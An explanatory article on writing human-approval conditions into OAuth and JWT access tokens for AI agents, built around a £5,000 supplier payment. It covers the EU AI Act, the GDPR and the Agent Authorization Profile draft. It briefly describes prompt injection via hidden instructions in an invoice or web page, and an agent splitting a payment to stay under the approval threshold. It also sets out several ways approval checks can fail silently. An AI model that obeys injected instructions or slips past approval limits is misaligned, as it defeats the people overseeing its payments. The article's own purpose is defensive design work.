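# Human oversight requirements in authorization tokens for AI agents

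## How access tokens work and where a person's approval fits

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks such as reading documents, placing orders and paying bills by calling other software. An agent that calls an online service commonly presents an access token, a credential that lets the service check what the agent may do. For some actions, such as a large payment, an organisation may also want a person to agree first. In 2026, several engineers have proposed writing that requirement into the token so that the service receiving the call can enforce it. Most of their designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft carries no endorsement and expires after six months unless it is renewed. The designs build on older token technology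 that the IETF has already standardised.

### The parties, and one request from start to finish

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) addresses the problem of sharing passwords with applications. Without OAuth, a person who wanted one application to use data in another had to give it their password. The application then had far more access than it needed, and the person could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. OAuth replaces the password with a token that has a limited scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a woman lets a printing service fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site without giving the service her password.

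Access tokens involve four parties. The resource owner can grant access to a protected resource, and the client is the application that requests access. The authorization server issues access tokens, and the resource server holds the resource and accepts the tokens. The verifier is the component that checks a token before an action runs. It is usually the resource server itself, but sometimes a gateway in front of it.

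The running example is a company that uses an accounts agent. Its accounts service offers three operations: `invoice.read`; `payment.draft`, which prepares a payment without sending it; and `payment.execute`, which sends the money. The agent may call all three, but a finance manager must approve any payment above £1,000 before it is sent. The test case is a payment of £5,000 to Example Ltd.

An accounts clerk, acting for the company as resource owner, sets up the agent. The agent's software sends the clerk's browser to the company's authorization server, where the clerk logs in and agrees to the access. The server returns a short-lived code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token. The agent attaches this token to each request, and the accounts service validates the token and, if it passes, carries out the request. The agent may also receive a refresh token, which it can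 exchange for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope when the old one expires, without the clerk's involvement. OAuth also has a client credentials grant, in which the agent obtains tokens on its own behalf and no person takes part.

Agent software has adopted this arrangement almost unchanged. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a convention for connecting language models to tools and data. Its *Authorization* (revision of 28 July 2026) treats the tool server as an OAuth resource server and the agent's side as an OAuth client, which must send its token with every HTTP request, though support for authorization is optional in MCP. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorization server establishes who the caller is and what it was granted, while the resource server decides whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call.

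### Inside a token

OAuth itself prescribes no format. A token may be a meaningless string that the service looks up, or it may carry its information inside it. The common format for the second kind is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined it as a set of claims, each a name paired with a value, which the issuer can sign. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, a standards-track specification of October 2021, laid down which claims an access token in this format must contain. Decoded, the accounts agent's token might look like this:

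```json
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256" }

{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk-1842",
  "client_id": "accounts-agent",
  "aud": "https://accounts.company.example",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "jti": "c41f09a7",
  "scope": "invoice.read payment.draft payment.execute"
}
```

The first block is a header that gives the token's type and signing method. The claims follow: the issuer (`iss`), the person whose access this is (`sub`), the client, the audience (`aud`), the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970 (here 09:00 and 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026), a unique identifier, and the scope, which lists the permitted kinds of access. In transit the token has a third part, the signature. The authorization server computes it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. If the agent added an operation to the scope, the signature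 would no longer match. The signature does not hide the contents, and anyone holding an unencrypted token can decode them.

Bertocci requires the service receiving a token to check that the token has the right type, that the issuer matches exactly, that the audience includes the service, that the signature is valid under the authorization server's keys, and that the token has not expired, with a few minutes' leeway for differences between clocks. If any check fails, the service rejects the token with an `invalid_token` error. The audience check stops a token for the accounts service from working at the payroll service, for example. After these checks, the service should use the token's scope together with "any other contextual information available" to allow or reject the call. The specification does not define how the service makes that decision.

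Suppose the agent asks at 09:40 to execute the £5,000 payment. The token passes every check, and its scope includes `payment.execute`. A scope string is a name that can't hold an amount or a payee, so this token contains nothing about the £1,000 limit. The accounts service will make the payment unless it has its own rule that blocks it.

### Showing that the presenter holds a key

An ordinary token is called a bearer token because it works for whoever has it. According to the security guidance of the Model Context Protocol (2026), attackers may obtain tokens from a client's storage or a server's logs. The remedy is proof of possession, which requires the presenter to show that it holds a particular private key.

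*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a standards-track specification by Fett, Campbell and colleagues (September 2023), describes one way to tie an access token to the client that requested it. The client creates a key pair and attaches a signed JWT, called the proof, to its token request. The authorization server ties the new token to the client's public key. Each later request carries a fresh proof, signed with the private key, that contains the HTTP method, the web address of the request, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token (a short fingerprint of it). The service checks these against the request it received and checks that the key that signed the proof is the one tied to the token, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

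The proof is of limited help for human approval because it covers the method and address but not the body of the request, where a payment's amount and payee would normally appear. If the accounts service takes all payments at one address, the proof for £50 to a stationer and the proof for £5,000 to Example Ltd differ only in their timestamp and identifier. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the rest of the request, though they allow extensions that cover more. They also acknowledge that malicious code running inside a browser-based client can use the client's key to make valid proofs, but they treat that threat as out of scope. A similar problem arises when an agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, an attack known as prompt injection, because the agent holds the key and its proofs are still valid.

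### What agents change

In OAuth, the user consents at the start so that access can continue while they are away. This is fairly harmless with a photo printer, because the user knows roughly what it will do. The accounts clerk knows much less about what the agent will do. By 15:20, when the invoice from Example Ltd arrives, the agent has renewed its token several times, each time with the scope the clerk agreed to at nine, before anyone had heard of this payment.

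Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed once the authorization server has issued it, while agents can come up with actions that nobody listed in a scope beforehand. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. This second argument is sometimes taken too far. No credential ever guaranteed a human employee's conduct either, and companies dealt with that by requiring a second signature on large payments.

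A task may also cross several services. Paying Example Ltd could involve a document store, a purchasing system and a bank, and because each token has an audience, each service needs its own token. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server must not accept or pass along a token meant for another service, so the accounts service cannot forward the agent's token to the bank. A new token must be issued, often by token exchange (trading one token for another at the authorization server), and it will include the £1,000 rule only if that step copies the rule across. The chain grows longer when agents hand work to other agents. Ibrahim and Li describe a coding agent that passes a task to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf, which in OAuth would take several nested tokens. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single hop well, but they find no deployed standard for verifying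 a longer chain.

According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that several programs use. A service that receives a shared key cannot tell from the key which agent is calling or which approval rule applies.

### Permission, condition and evidence

"The agent needs approval for large payments" runs together several things that a token can carry, and they behave differently.

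| What the token carries | In the example | When it can first exist |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may call `payment.execute` | When the authorization server issues the token |
| Condition on the permission | Above £1,000, a finance manager must approve before the payment runs | When the authorization server issues the token |
| Evidence that someone met the condition | A signed record that a finance manager approved £5,000 to Example Ltd | After the payment's details are known and the manager has agreed |

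The last column matters most in practice. A token does not change after it is issued, so one that the agent held before the invoice arrived cannot contain evidence about this payment. The evidence has to be sent alongside the token or inside a new one. A verifier that receives a condition without evidence can only hold the payment back. The actions that fall outside the condition make up the agent's autonomous authority, which means the agent can complete them without further human approval. In this example, they are reading invoices, drafting payments of any size, and sending payments of up to £1,000.

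An OAuth token may include claims that record when the user logged in and how strong the authentication was, but these claims are not evidence of approval. Bertocci specifies that they stay the same in every token derived from one authorization, including refreshed and exchanged tokens, so at 15:20 they still describe the clerk's login at 09:00.

The other is what MCP calls step-up authorization. If a token's scope is too narrow, the tool server should reply with an `insufficient_scope` error that lists the required scopes, and the client may then request a token with broader scope, involving the user if necessary. The server may determine the required scopes from the details of the request, so the accounts service could require a special scope, such as `payment.large`, for any payment above £1,000. This would involve a person at the right moment, but that person would be the clerk, who logs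 in, rather than a finance manager. The new token would also allow every large payment until it expires, and it would contain no record that a finance manager agreed to pay Example Ltd.

### A box on the agent's side, or a check at the service

The familiar way to involve a person is a confirmation box in the agent's own software, such as "Pay £5,000 to Example Ltd?" The tools specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that applications show such prompts and that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but the protocol does not mandate any particular form of user interaction.

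A confirmation box like this is easy to add, works with any service, and catches honest mistakes before the request is sent. However, the accounts service receives no record of it. The service gets the same request with the same valid token whether the finance manager compared the invoice with the purchase order, the clerk clicked "yes" without looking, or someone had switched the prompt off last week.

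South, Marro and colleagues (2025) criticized this one-sidedness in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. A user can instruct an agent to stay within limits, and the agent's operator can block certain actions, but neither measure informs the service of the limits. In their example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent cannot process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the text records alone, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat. If the portal had been told of this limitation, it could have requested that a human review the recording.

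South and colleagues proposed three tokens. An ID token, already used in everyday logins, would identify the user. An agent-ID token would describe the agent. A new delegation token, signed by the user, would refer to both and set out the agent's scope limits, its expiry time and, optionally, addresses for logging. South and colleagues also discussed approval prompts, including a policy that sends anything neither explicitly allowed nor explicitly forbidden to a person. They warned of prompt fatigue, in which people who see too many requests grant them unread. But they discussed approval separately from the tokens, and the delegation token as they describe it has no field for a required approval or for proof that someone gave it.

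The drafts of 2026 address this gap by putting the approval condition in the token. The accounts service then compares the £5,000 request with the £1,000 threshold, looks for evidence of a finance manager's approval, finds none and refuses, regardless of what appeared on screen at the agent's end. A company that runs its own accounts service could get the same result from a rule in that service's settings, and probably should. Putting the condition in the token is more useful when someone else runs the service for many customers with different thresholds and approvers, because each customer's authorization server can send its rule with the call. The Agent Authorization Profile, one of the drafts, uses a dedicated oversight claim for this.

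In the JWT standard, Jones and colleagues require software to ignore any claim it does not understand, unless the application demands otherwise. An accounts service that has never implemented the oversight claim would therefore validate the token, ignore the condition, find `payment.execute` in the scope and send the £5,000. The agent would not prevent this, because Bertocci forbids clients to inspect their own tokens, and an agent that follows the rule does not know that the condition exists. The company has to establish that the service enforces the claim before it lets the authorization server rely on the claim when issuing `payment.execute`.

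## What an oversight condition has to specify

If the accounts service enforces the oversight claim, it needs a rule that software can apply. A new colleague told that "a finance manager must approve any payment above £1,000" could ask about anything unclear. Because the service can't, whoever writes the condition has to settle those points beforehand.

### Filling the gaps in a one-line rule

The condition has to identify the operation by the name used in the service, here `payment.execute`, and specify the relevant arguments (the values the agent supplies with the call). The service needs only the amount and currency to work out whether the rule applies, but the approval also has to cover the payee and bank account. A manager who agreed to pay £5,000 to Example Ltd did not agree to pay it to someone else, or to a bank account that Example Ltd has never used before. European payment rules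 tie a customer's approval to the amount and payee for much the same reason.

A broader rule is quicker to write. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a practitioner's checklist, sorts agent actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and recommends deciding for each class how independently the agent may act. But a service that receives a rule about "spending" has to work out which of its operations count as spending.

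"Above £1,000" excludes exactly £1,000, so an agent could settle the £5,000 invoice in five payments of £1,000 without any approval. This could happen without anyone intending it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, that agents with broad instructions can try several paths to a goal in ways that are hard to predict. Applying the threshold to the total paid to each payee over 24 hours would prevent this, but the service must then keep its own running total, because the agent's token has no record of earlier payments. The rule must also specify how to handle an invoice in euros. The simplest option is to require approval for every payment in another currency.

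Naming a role, such as "a finance manager", keeps the rule working when someone goes on holiday or resigns, but the service then needs a trustworthy way to find out who currently holds the role. The condition should also exclude whoever set up the agent. Otherwise, a clerk who set up an agent and was later promoted to finance manager could approve its payments. *Tips for Leaders* also recommends naming a stand-in for when the approver is away and someone who can undo a wrong action. A rule that requires two approvals has to specify that they come from different people, or one manager could give both.

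The condition also has to specify when oversight happens. A person can approve an action before it runs, watch it and step in, or review it afterwards. The service can enforce prior approval by holding the call back, but it can't enforce later review this way because it can only send a record to the reviewer, who may not read it. Later review works best for actions that are easy to reverse, unlike sending a payment. Sometimes a company can redesign an action to make it easier to reverse. *Tips for Leaders* suggests letting an agent disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them, and a payment could similarly wait until the next morning so that a manager has time to cancel it.

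Approval also needs two time limits, one for how long the agent waits for an answer and another for how long a "yes" remains usable. Without the second limit, the agent could use Monday's approval a month later, even after the company had discovered that the invoice was a duplicate. Approval also needs a limit on the number of uses, because an approval that works twice can pay the same invoice twice. These limits are all separate from the token's expiry time. The exemption for small payments can have its own end date. *Tips for Leaders* recommends that an agent's freedom to act without approval lapse on a fixed date unless the accountable person renews it.

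Finally, the condition has to specify what happens if the manager doesn't answer. The service can refuse the payment, keep holding it or ask someone else. It could also treat silence as consent, but then it is only notifying the manager, not requiring approval. Government guidance covered by TechInformed recommends that organisations quarantine requests to delete logs or audit records until a human reviewer approves them.

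### The £1,000 rule written out

The combined rule might look like this. The field names are made up for illustration.

```json
{
  "action": "payment.execute",
  "applies_when": {
    "amount_above": "1000.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "add_up": "same payee, 24 hours",
    "other_currencies": "always"
  },
  "approver": {
    "role": "finance-manager",
    "exclude": ["clerk-1842"],
    "stand_in": "finance-director"
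  },
  "approvals_needed": 1,
  "timing": "before",
  "approval_covers": ["amount", "currency", "payee_account"],
  "approval_valid_for": "30 minutes",
  "uses": 1,
  "wait_for_answer": "2 hours",
  "if_no_answer": "ask stand-in for 2 hours, then refuse"
}
```

The agent tries to pay Example Ltd at 15:20. The service holds the payment, and the finance manager has until 17:20 to respond. If she approves it at 16:45, the agent has until 17:15 to send exactly £5,000 to that account, once. If she doesn't respond in time, the request passes to the finance director, and the service refuses it if the director hasn't approved it by 19:20. The drafted payment is still available the next morning, because drafting needs no approval.

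Most of these values are business decisions, and another company might reasonably allow a whole day for an answer. Leaving a field out is riskier, because the service will then either refuse every such payment or fall back on a default the company never chose.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The company sets the £1,000 rule itself, so it can word the rule to suit the software. Laws on human oversight are harder to express in the fields.

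The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the high-risk areas. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore a better test case than one that pays suppliers, because the requirement would probably apply to the first but normally not to the second.

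These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law regulates.

The official text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A provider may build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation using the system, to put in place. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

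- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state through a "stop" button or similar procedure

This list does not include prior approval. A recruiter might provide adequate oversight without approving each step if she monitors the screening agent, understands its rankings and can discard them. Even approving every rejection might not be enough if she cannot tell when a ranking is wrong.

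The power to stop is particularly hard to provide with tokens, because a service that checks a signed token by itself, without asking the authorization server, will accept it until it expires, which could take an hour in the accounts example. Shorter lifetimes or a live check with the authorization server would reduce that delay. But refusing the agent's next call does not necessarily leave things in a safe state. If the screening agent has emailed 40 of 100 applicants when the recruiter stops it, someone has to find out which 40 and decide what to do about the rest.

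Article 14 does require human confirmation in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act or decide on the basis of a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Under Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from one or more entities and may include the person operating the system. The exclusion that made sense for the accounts clerk would therefore go further than this rule requires.

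A token can require two approvals before an action by setting `approvals_needed` to 2 and `timing` to `before`, but it is harder to specify which actions need them. Article 14 restricts any action based on a face match, which could be a call to a door lock, a message to a guard or an entry on a watch list, each at a different service. The door-lock service cannot tell that a face match prompted a request unless the agent or an earlier service passes that fact along. Counting signatures also does not establish that the two people worked separately, since the second may have signed because the first already had.

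### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22, as enacted, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

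Paying Example Ltd raises no Article 22 question because the payee is a company, but rejecting a job applicant may well raise one. The employer could add a condition that a recruiter must approve every rejection before the agent sends it, and the fields above can express that rule. Whether this takes the decision out of Article 22 depends on whether the decision is still based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement should be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a recruiter approves 300 rejections in ten minutes, all 300 signatures are valid, but the employer would struggle to argue that a person made the decisions.

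If the employer relies on an exception instead, a human gets involved only after the decision, and the applicant has to initiate this. The applicant holds no token and may not know that an agent was involved. The agent's token could contain the address of an appeals procedure, so that the rejection email includes it, but the employer still has to staff the procedure.

### What NIST and Singapore recommend

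NIST published ten design principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026 in a blog post, Booth et al.'s *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should be brought in as the stakes rise, and the agent's actions should be recorded in a form it can't alter. Organisations apply the principles according to the risk of the transaction, so each must decide what counts as high stakes and who approves.

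The ten principles are a non-binding starting blueprint for a planned NIST practice guide with worked implementations, and NIST acknowledges that current standards do not yet fully meet all of them. They grew out of *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), a draft concept paper released for comment by NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The paper left organisations responsible for their own risk assessments.

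NIST's August post is more specific about approvals, mostly in warning about their risks. NIST compares the prompt fatigue that South and colleagues warned of to attacks that flood a user with login prompts until the user accepts one, and concludes that careless approvals undermine the accountability they were meant to provide. That is a reason not to lower the threshold from £1,000 to £50 as a precaution. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of planned actions at once. An oversight condition that uses flight plans would have to define which departures from the plan require a new approval.

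Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), on 22 January 2026. IMDA wants organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight works. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as its example of an irreversible action, so the accounts agent is the kind of case the framework is meant to cover. The law firm CMS adds that human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. This framework is not binding either. The responsible ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance to organisations in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

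Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that IMDA also recommends requiring approval for outlier behaviour and suggests auditing how often people override the agent. A threshold field does not capture outliers well, because a £900 payment to a new supplier at three in the morning may be more unusual than a £5,000 payment to Example Ltd. Only a system that has data on the usual pattern of payments can detect the difference.

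Of these texts, then, only the GDPR creates a legal duty today.

### Which demands fit in a token

The table sorts the main demands by what a token can do with them.

| Demand | Where it comes from | What a token can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an irreversible action | Singapore's framework | State the action, threshold, approver and timing |
| Confirmation by two people | AI Act, Article 14 | State the number and require different people |
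| A way to halt the system safely | AI Act, Article 14 | Point to the stop procedure |
| A way to contest a decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Point to the appeals procedure |
| Regular audits of oversight | Singapore's framework | Point to where approval records go |
| Understanding of the system and its limits | AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing |
| Competence and real authority to refuse | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Nothing beyond naming a role or qualification |

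A pointer to the stop procedure has some value, because a service could refuse to run an action if the address were missing. But the service could not tell from the address whether anyone would respond.

Adding a field such as `approver_trained: true`, signed by the authorization server, would not change the last two rows. The field would show that a training record exists, but not that the recruiter understands why the agent ranked this applicant last. Authority is even harder to show in a token. Article 26 requires deployers to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone whose manager questions every refusal lacks that authority, even with a "reject" button on the screen, but their token would be identical to that of someone who has it.

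*How to Test for Compliance* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. Token fields are well suited to checklists. An auditor can read them to confirm that the hiring agent needed a recruiter's approval, and that the approval came before each rejection and had not lapsed. To learn whether the recruiter catches mistakes, the auditor would need an experiment, such as slipping rankings known to be bad into her queue and counting how many she stops.

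### Whether an approval step satisfies Article 14

Companies already sell approval steps of this kind, and Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two. Hypr's AgentPass routes an agent's tool calls through a gateway and, for sensitive operations, prompts a human supervisor to authorise the action with a passkey, a login key stored on a device. Proof's x401 lets a website request evidence that an identified person approved an action. The person reviews the action and authorises it biometrically, and a hardware-protected key signs the result so that the website can check it. Biometric Update doesn't report either company making a claim about Article 14, and Article 14 would not support a claim that such a step is enough by itself.

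An approval step could count as one of the measures that a provider builds in or a deployer adds. It lets the overseer refuse an output before it takes effect, which covers part of the fourth ability on the list. Reversing an output afterwards and halting an agent mid-task each need a separate function. The other abilities depend on what the overseer knows and what the screen shows her. If the prompt reads "Send rejection to applicant 212?" with no application attached, a passkey can prove that the recruiter approved the rejection, but she had no way to assess it.

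## The oversight claim in the Agent Authorization Profile

The £1,000 rule has ten entries when written out in full. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) uses only two, a list of actions that need a person's approval and a pointer to where the approval comes from.

The profile is Cruz's Internet-Draft `draft-aap-oauth-profile-01`, dated 7 February 2026. Its header names the IETF's OAuth Working Group and gives its intended status as standards track, but the IETF's record lists it as an individual submission with no intended status. The draft expired on 11 August 2026, though anyone may still read it and build on it.

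### Two fields and a refusal

An AAP token is a signed JWT with extra claims. Three of them are mandatory: `agent` identifies the agent, `task` records what the token is for, and `capabilities` lists the actions the agent may carry out, each with optional limits such as an hourly quota. The `oversight` claim is optional. Cruz's example agent researches and drafts articles for a website, and its token contains this:

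```json
"oversight": {
  "requires_human_approval_for": ["cms.publish", "execute.payment"],
  "approval_reference": "policy-id"
}
```

The prefix `cms` stands for content management system, the software behind the website. The agent needs a person's approval to publish an article or make a payment.

Cruz assumes that agents may be adversarial and try to get around their limits, so the service has to enforce those limits. Suppose the research agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to publish an advertisement. The agent may try to do so, but the instructions can't change the list, because the authorization server has signed it. Cruz counts human oversight of high-impact actions among the defences against this kind of attack.

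The service must check the list before it acts, and it must not complete a listed action automatically. It must refuse with HTTP status 403 and the error code `aap_approval_required`. Status 403 means that the token is genuine but does not permit this request, whereas 401 means that the token itself is no good. For the £5,000 payment, the refusal might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden

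{
  "error": "aap_approval_required",
  "error_description": "This action requires human approval",
  "approval_reference": "https://approvals.company.example/payments"
}
```

Cruz is inconsistent about whether the service must include the reference, which is optional in the validation rules, recommended in the security considerations and mandatory in the conformance checklist. An agent that receives the refusal should show the reference to its operator, the organisation or person that registered the agent. The request for approval therefore goes through the agent. If hidden instructions lead the agent to drop the request, nobody hears about the payment, but the payment doesn't go out either. The refusal has no field for the amount or payee, so the finance manager who opens the link will see those details only if the service has sent them to the approval system separately.

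The form of the reference also varies. In the example token it is the placeholder `policy-id`, while in Cruz's sample refusal it is a web address ending in a task number. Cruz's pseudocode copies the token's value unchanged into the refusal, so if a company put a policy number in its tokens, its agents would show operators that number instead of a link they could open.

### Running the example token

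Cruz includes one complete payload. Its capabilities are `search.web` and `cms.create_draft`, and its oversight claim is the one above. Read strictly, this token never works, because it expires at midnight UTC at the start of 1 January 2024, exactly when its permitted time window opens. The example therefore assumes that the window opened a day earlier, and that at 23:30 the agent has finished a draft and calls `cms.publish`. The table shows what happens to that call under Cruz's token, and then under a copy with a `cms.publish` capability added.

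| Check | Token as published | With `cms.publish` added |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, expiry, audience, issuer | Pass | Pass |
| Agent, task, delegation | Pass | Pass |
| Capability for this action | None: 403, `aap_invalid_capability` | Found |
| Limits on the capability | Not reached | None set |
| Oversight list | Not reached | Listed: 403, `aap_approval_required` |

The published token doesn't grant permission to publish, so the service rejects the call as unauthorised before checking the oversight list. Similarly, in one of Cruz's test cases, a token that grants only `search.web` must produce `aap_invalid_capability` when the agent tries to publish.

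Both runs end in a 403, but the agent should react differently to each. After `aap_invalid_capability` it should stop retrying and request a token with the right capabilities. After `aap_approval_required` it should go to its operator. Approval from the website's editor would make no difference in the first case, because approval can only release a permission the agent already has.

The second run also depends on the service interpreting the token's purpose, `research_and_draft_article`, loosely. Cruz requires services to reject requests that clearly fall outside the purpose, and a strict service might treat publishing as outside it. The service would then refuse the request with a third error code, `aap_task_mismatch`, regardless of the token's capabilities.

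The mismatch between the two lists may be deliberate. An organisation could copy one general list of sensitive actions into every token, whether or not the agent is allowed to perform them. Cruz's sample policy for an authorization server similarly requires approval for `data.delete` without allowing any agent to delete data. The extra entries do no harm, but a developer who copies the example to build an agent that publishes with approval will get one that can't publish at all. The obvious fix is to add the capability, after which only the oversight list prevents the agent from publishing without approval.

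### After the editor approves

Suppose the editor approves the article at 23:40 and the agent tries again with the same token. The service refuses again with the same code, because `cms.publish` is still on the list and the profile has no field, in the token or in the request, for showing that the editor agreed. Cruz leaves the approval mechanism out of scope and suggests either a fresh login at a higher level of assurance or an external approval system, but doesn't define how the result of either gets back to the service.

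Repeated attempts can make things worse because Cruz's quota rules count both failed requests and retries. If the `cms.publish` capability allows five requests an hour, an agent that retries once a minute to check for approval will use up its quota in five minutes. After that, the service returns status 429, "too many requests", and the agent can't use the editor's approval with that token until the next hour starts.

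There are two possible solutions, and each needs a rule that Cruz didn't write. One is for the service to keep the request, ask the editor itself and publish the article once the editor agrees. The ban on completing a listed action "automatically" doesn't rule this out. However, the security considerations require a 403 whenever the action is on the list, and the pseudocode has no branch for an action that someone has approved. A service that follows either exactly would refuse the action even after the editor approved it.

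Alternatively, the authorization server could learn of the approval and issue a new token that allows `cms.publish` and leaves it off the oversight list. It could also use the profile's existing limits to set a quota of one request a day. But the new token would work for any article, including one the editor has never seen. In the accounts example, it would allow one payment of any amount to anyone. The quota is also a poor substitute for a single-use approval. A failed attempt uses it up, and because it resets at midnight UTC, a token valid from 23:55 to 00:05 would allow two payments.

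### Why the list cannot hold the £1,000 rule

The oversight list contains only action names. If the company lists `payment.execute`, the finance manager has to approve every payment, including £12 for printer paper. If the company leaves it off, the agent can send £5,000 to Example Ltd without approval.

The limits attached to capabilities don't solve this. Cruz defines limits on the number of requests, domains, network addresses, times, delegation depth, data size and sensitivity, HTTP methods and regions, but none on money. Organisations may add their own, so the company could create a `max_amount` of £1,000 for `payment.execute`. The service would then reject the £5,000 payment for breaking the limit, without sending it to an approver. Listing `payment.execute` twice, with and without the limit, wouldn't help either, because the oversight list identifies actions by name, so it would cover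 both entries.

One workaround is to split the operation into `payment.execute_small` and `payment.execute_large` and list only the second. The accounts service then has to store the £1,000 threshold in its own settings, which the token was supposed to make unnecessary.

In Cruz's sample policy, the entry for `cms.publish` has its own `requires_oversight` flag. It would be better if the token's capabilities also carried such a flag, because one entry could then allow payments up to £1,000 without approval and a second could require approval for larger ones. The service would have to check the second entry when a payment exceeded the first one's limit, but the current text gives conflicting instructions for this case. Any matching capability is enough to authorise a request, yet the service uses the first match and must deny the whole request if it fails a limit.

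The oversight list also depends on exact spelling, because services must compare action names exactly, including case, and wildcards such as `cms.*` are not allowed. A misspelt name in the capabilities only leaves the agent with a permission it can't use, but one in the oversight list switches off the approval requirement for that action. The accounts service calls its operation `payment.execute`, while Cruz's example list has `execute.payment`. If a company copied the example unchanged, its token would appear to require approval for payments, but its agent would make them without approval. The same thing happens when a service introduces a new version of an operation under a new name and nobody updates the list.

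The other parts of the £1,000 rule, such as who approves and how long the approval lasts, would have to be in the policy that `approval_reference` points to. Size is a reason to keep them out of the token, since many web servers reject request headers above 8 KB and Cruz recommends a warning once a token exceeds 4 KB. But the profile defines no format for the policy, so a service can pass the reference on without being able to apply the policy.

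### Inconsistencies that affect enforcement

Cruz recommends a validation order of twelve steps, from extracting the token to enforcing the limits on the matching capability, but none of them checks the oversight requirement. The pseudocode does include this check, as the seventh of its nine steps, and the duty to enforce oversight appears elsewhere as mandatory. The omission is probably accidental, but a numbered list is easy to turn into code. A developer who implements only these twelve steps will build a service that completes them all in the second run above and then publishes the article without checking the oversight requirement.

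The Agent Authorization Profile's performance advice carries a similar risk. To help services withstand floods of requests, it recommends caching validation results by token identifier so that the same token isn't validated twice. But the pseudocode checks both the token and the requested action in a single function that returns "authorized". If a developer caches that result under the token's identifier, the authorization for a harmless web search at 23:00 could be reused to allow `cms.publish` at 23:30. Only results that don't depend on the action, such as the signature check, are safe to reuse, and the service still needs to check the token's expiry time on each request.

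The profile also uses two names for the same field. The explanation of the claim refers to `requires_approval_for`, but the examples and validation rules use `requires_human_approval_for`. If the authorization server's developer uses the first name and the service's developer uses the second, the service finds no actions that need approval. The explanation also mentions `max_autonomous_scope`, presumably a limit on what the agent may do alone, but doesn't give its values or a rule for checking it.

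Under the profile, services should demand proof of possession when a further field, `oversight.level`, is "approval" or higher. The main text doesn't list or rank the levels, so a developer can't tell what is higher than approval. Separate schema files, which Cruz treats as binding, may settle some of these points, but a company should compare them with the text before relying on either.

Cruz also describes the claim names as registered, but the public registry that Jones and colleagues set up for JWT claims, last updated on 20 July 2026, has no entry for `oversight`, `agent`, `task` or `capabilities`. It does list `delegation`, but that entry belongs to OpenID Federation, a separate standard for establishing trust between organisations. Another vendor could therefore use `oversight` to mean something else, and a service that accepts tokens from both vendors would have to check the issuer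 to know which meaning applies.

### Services that do not know the claim

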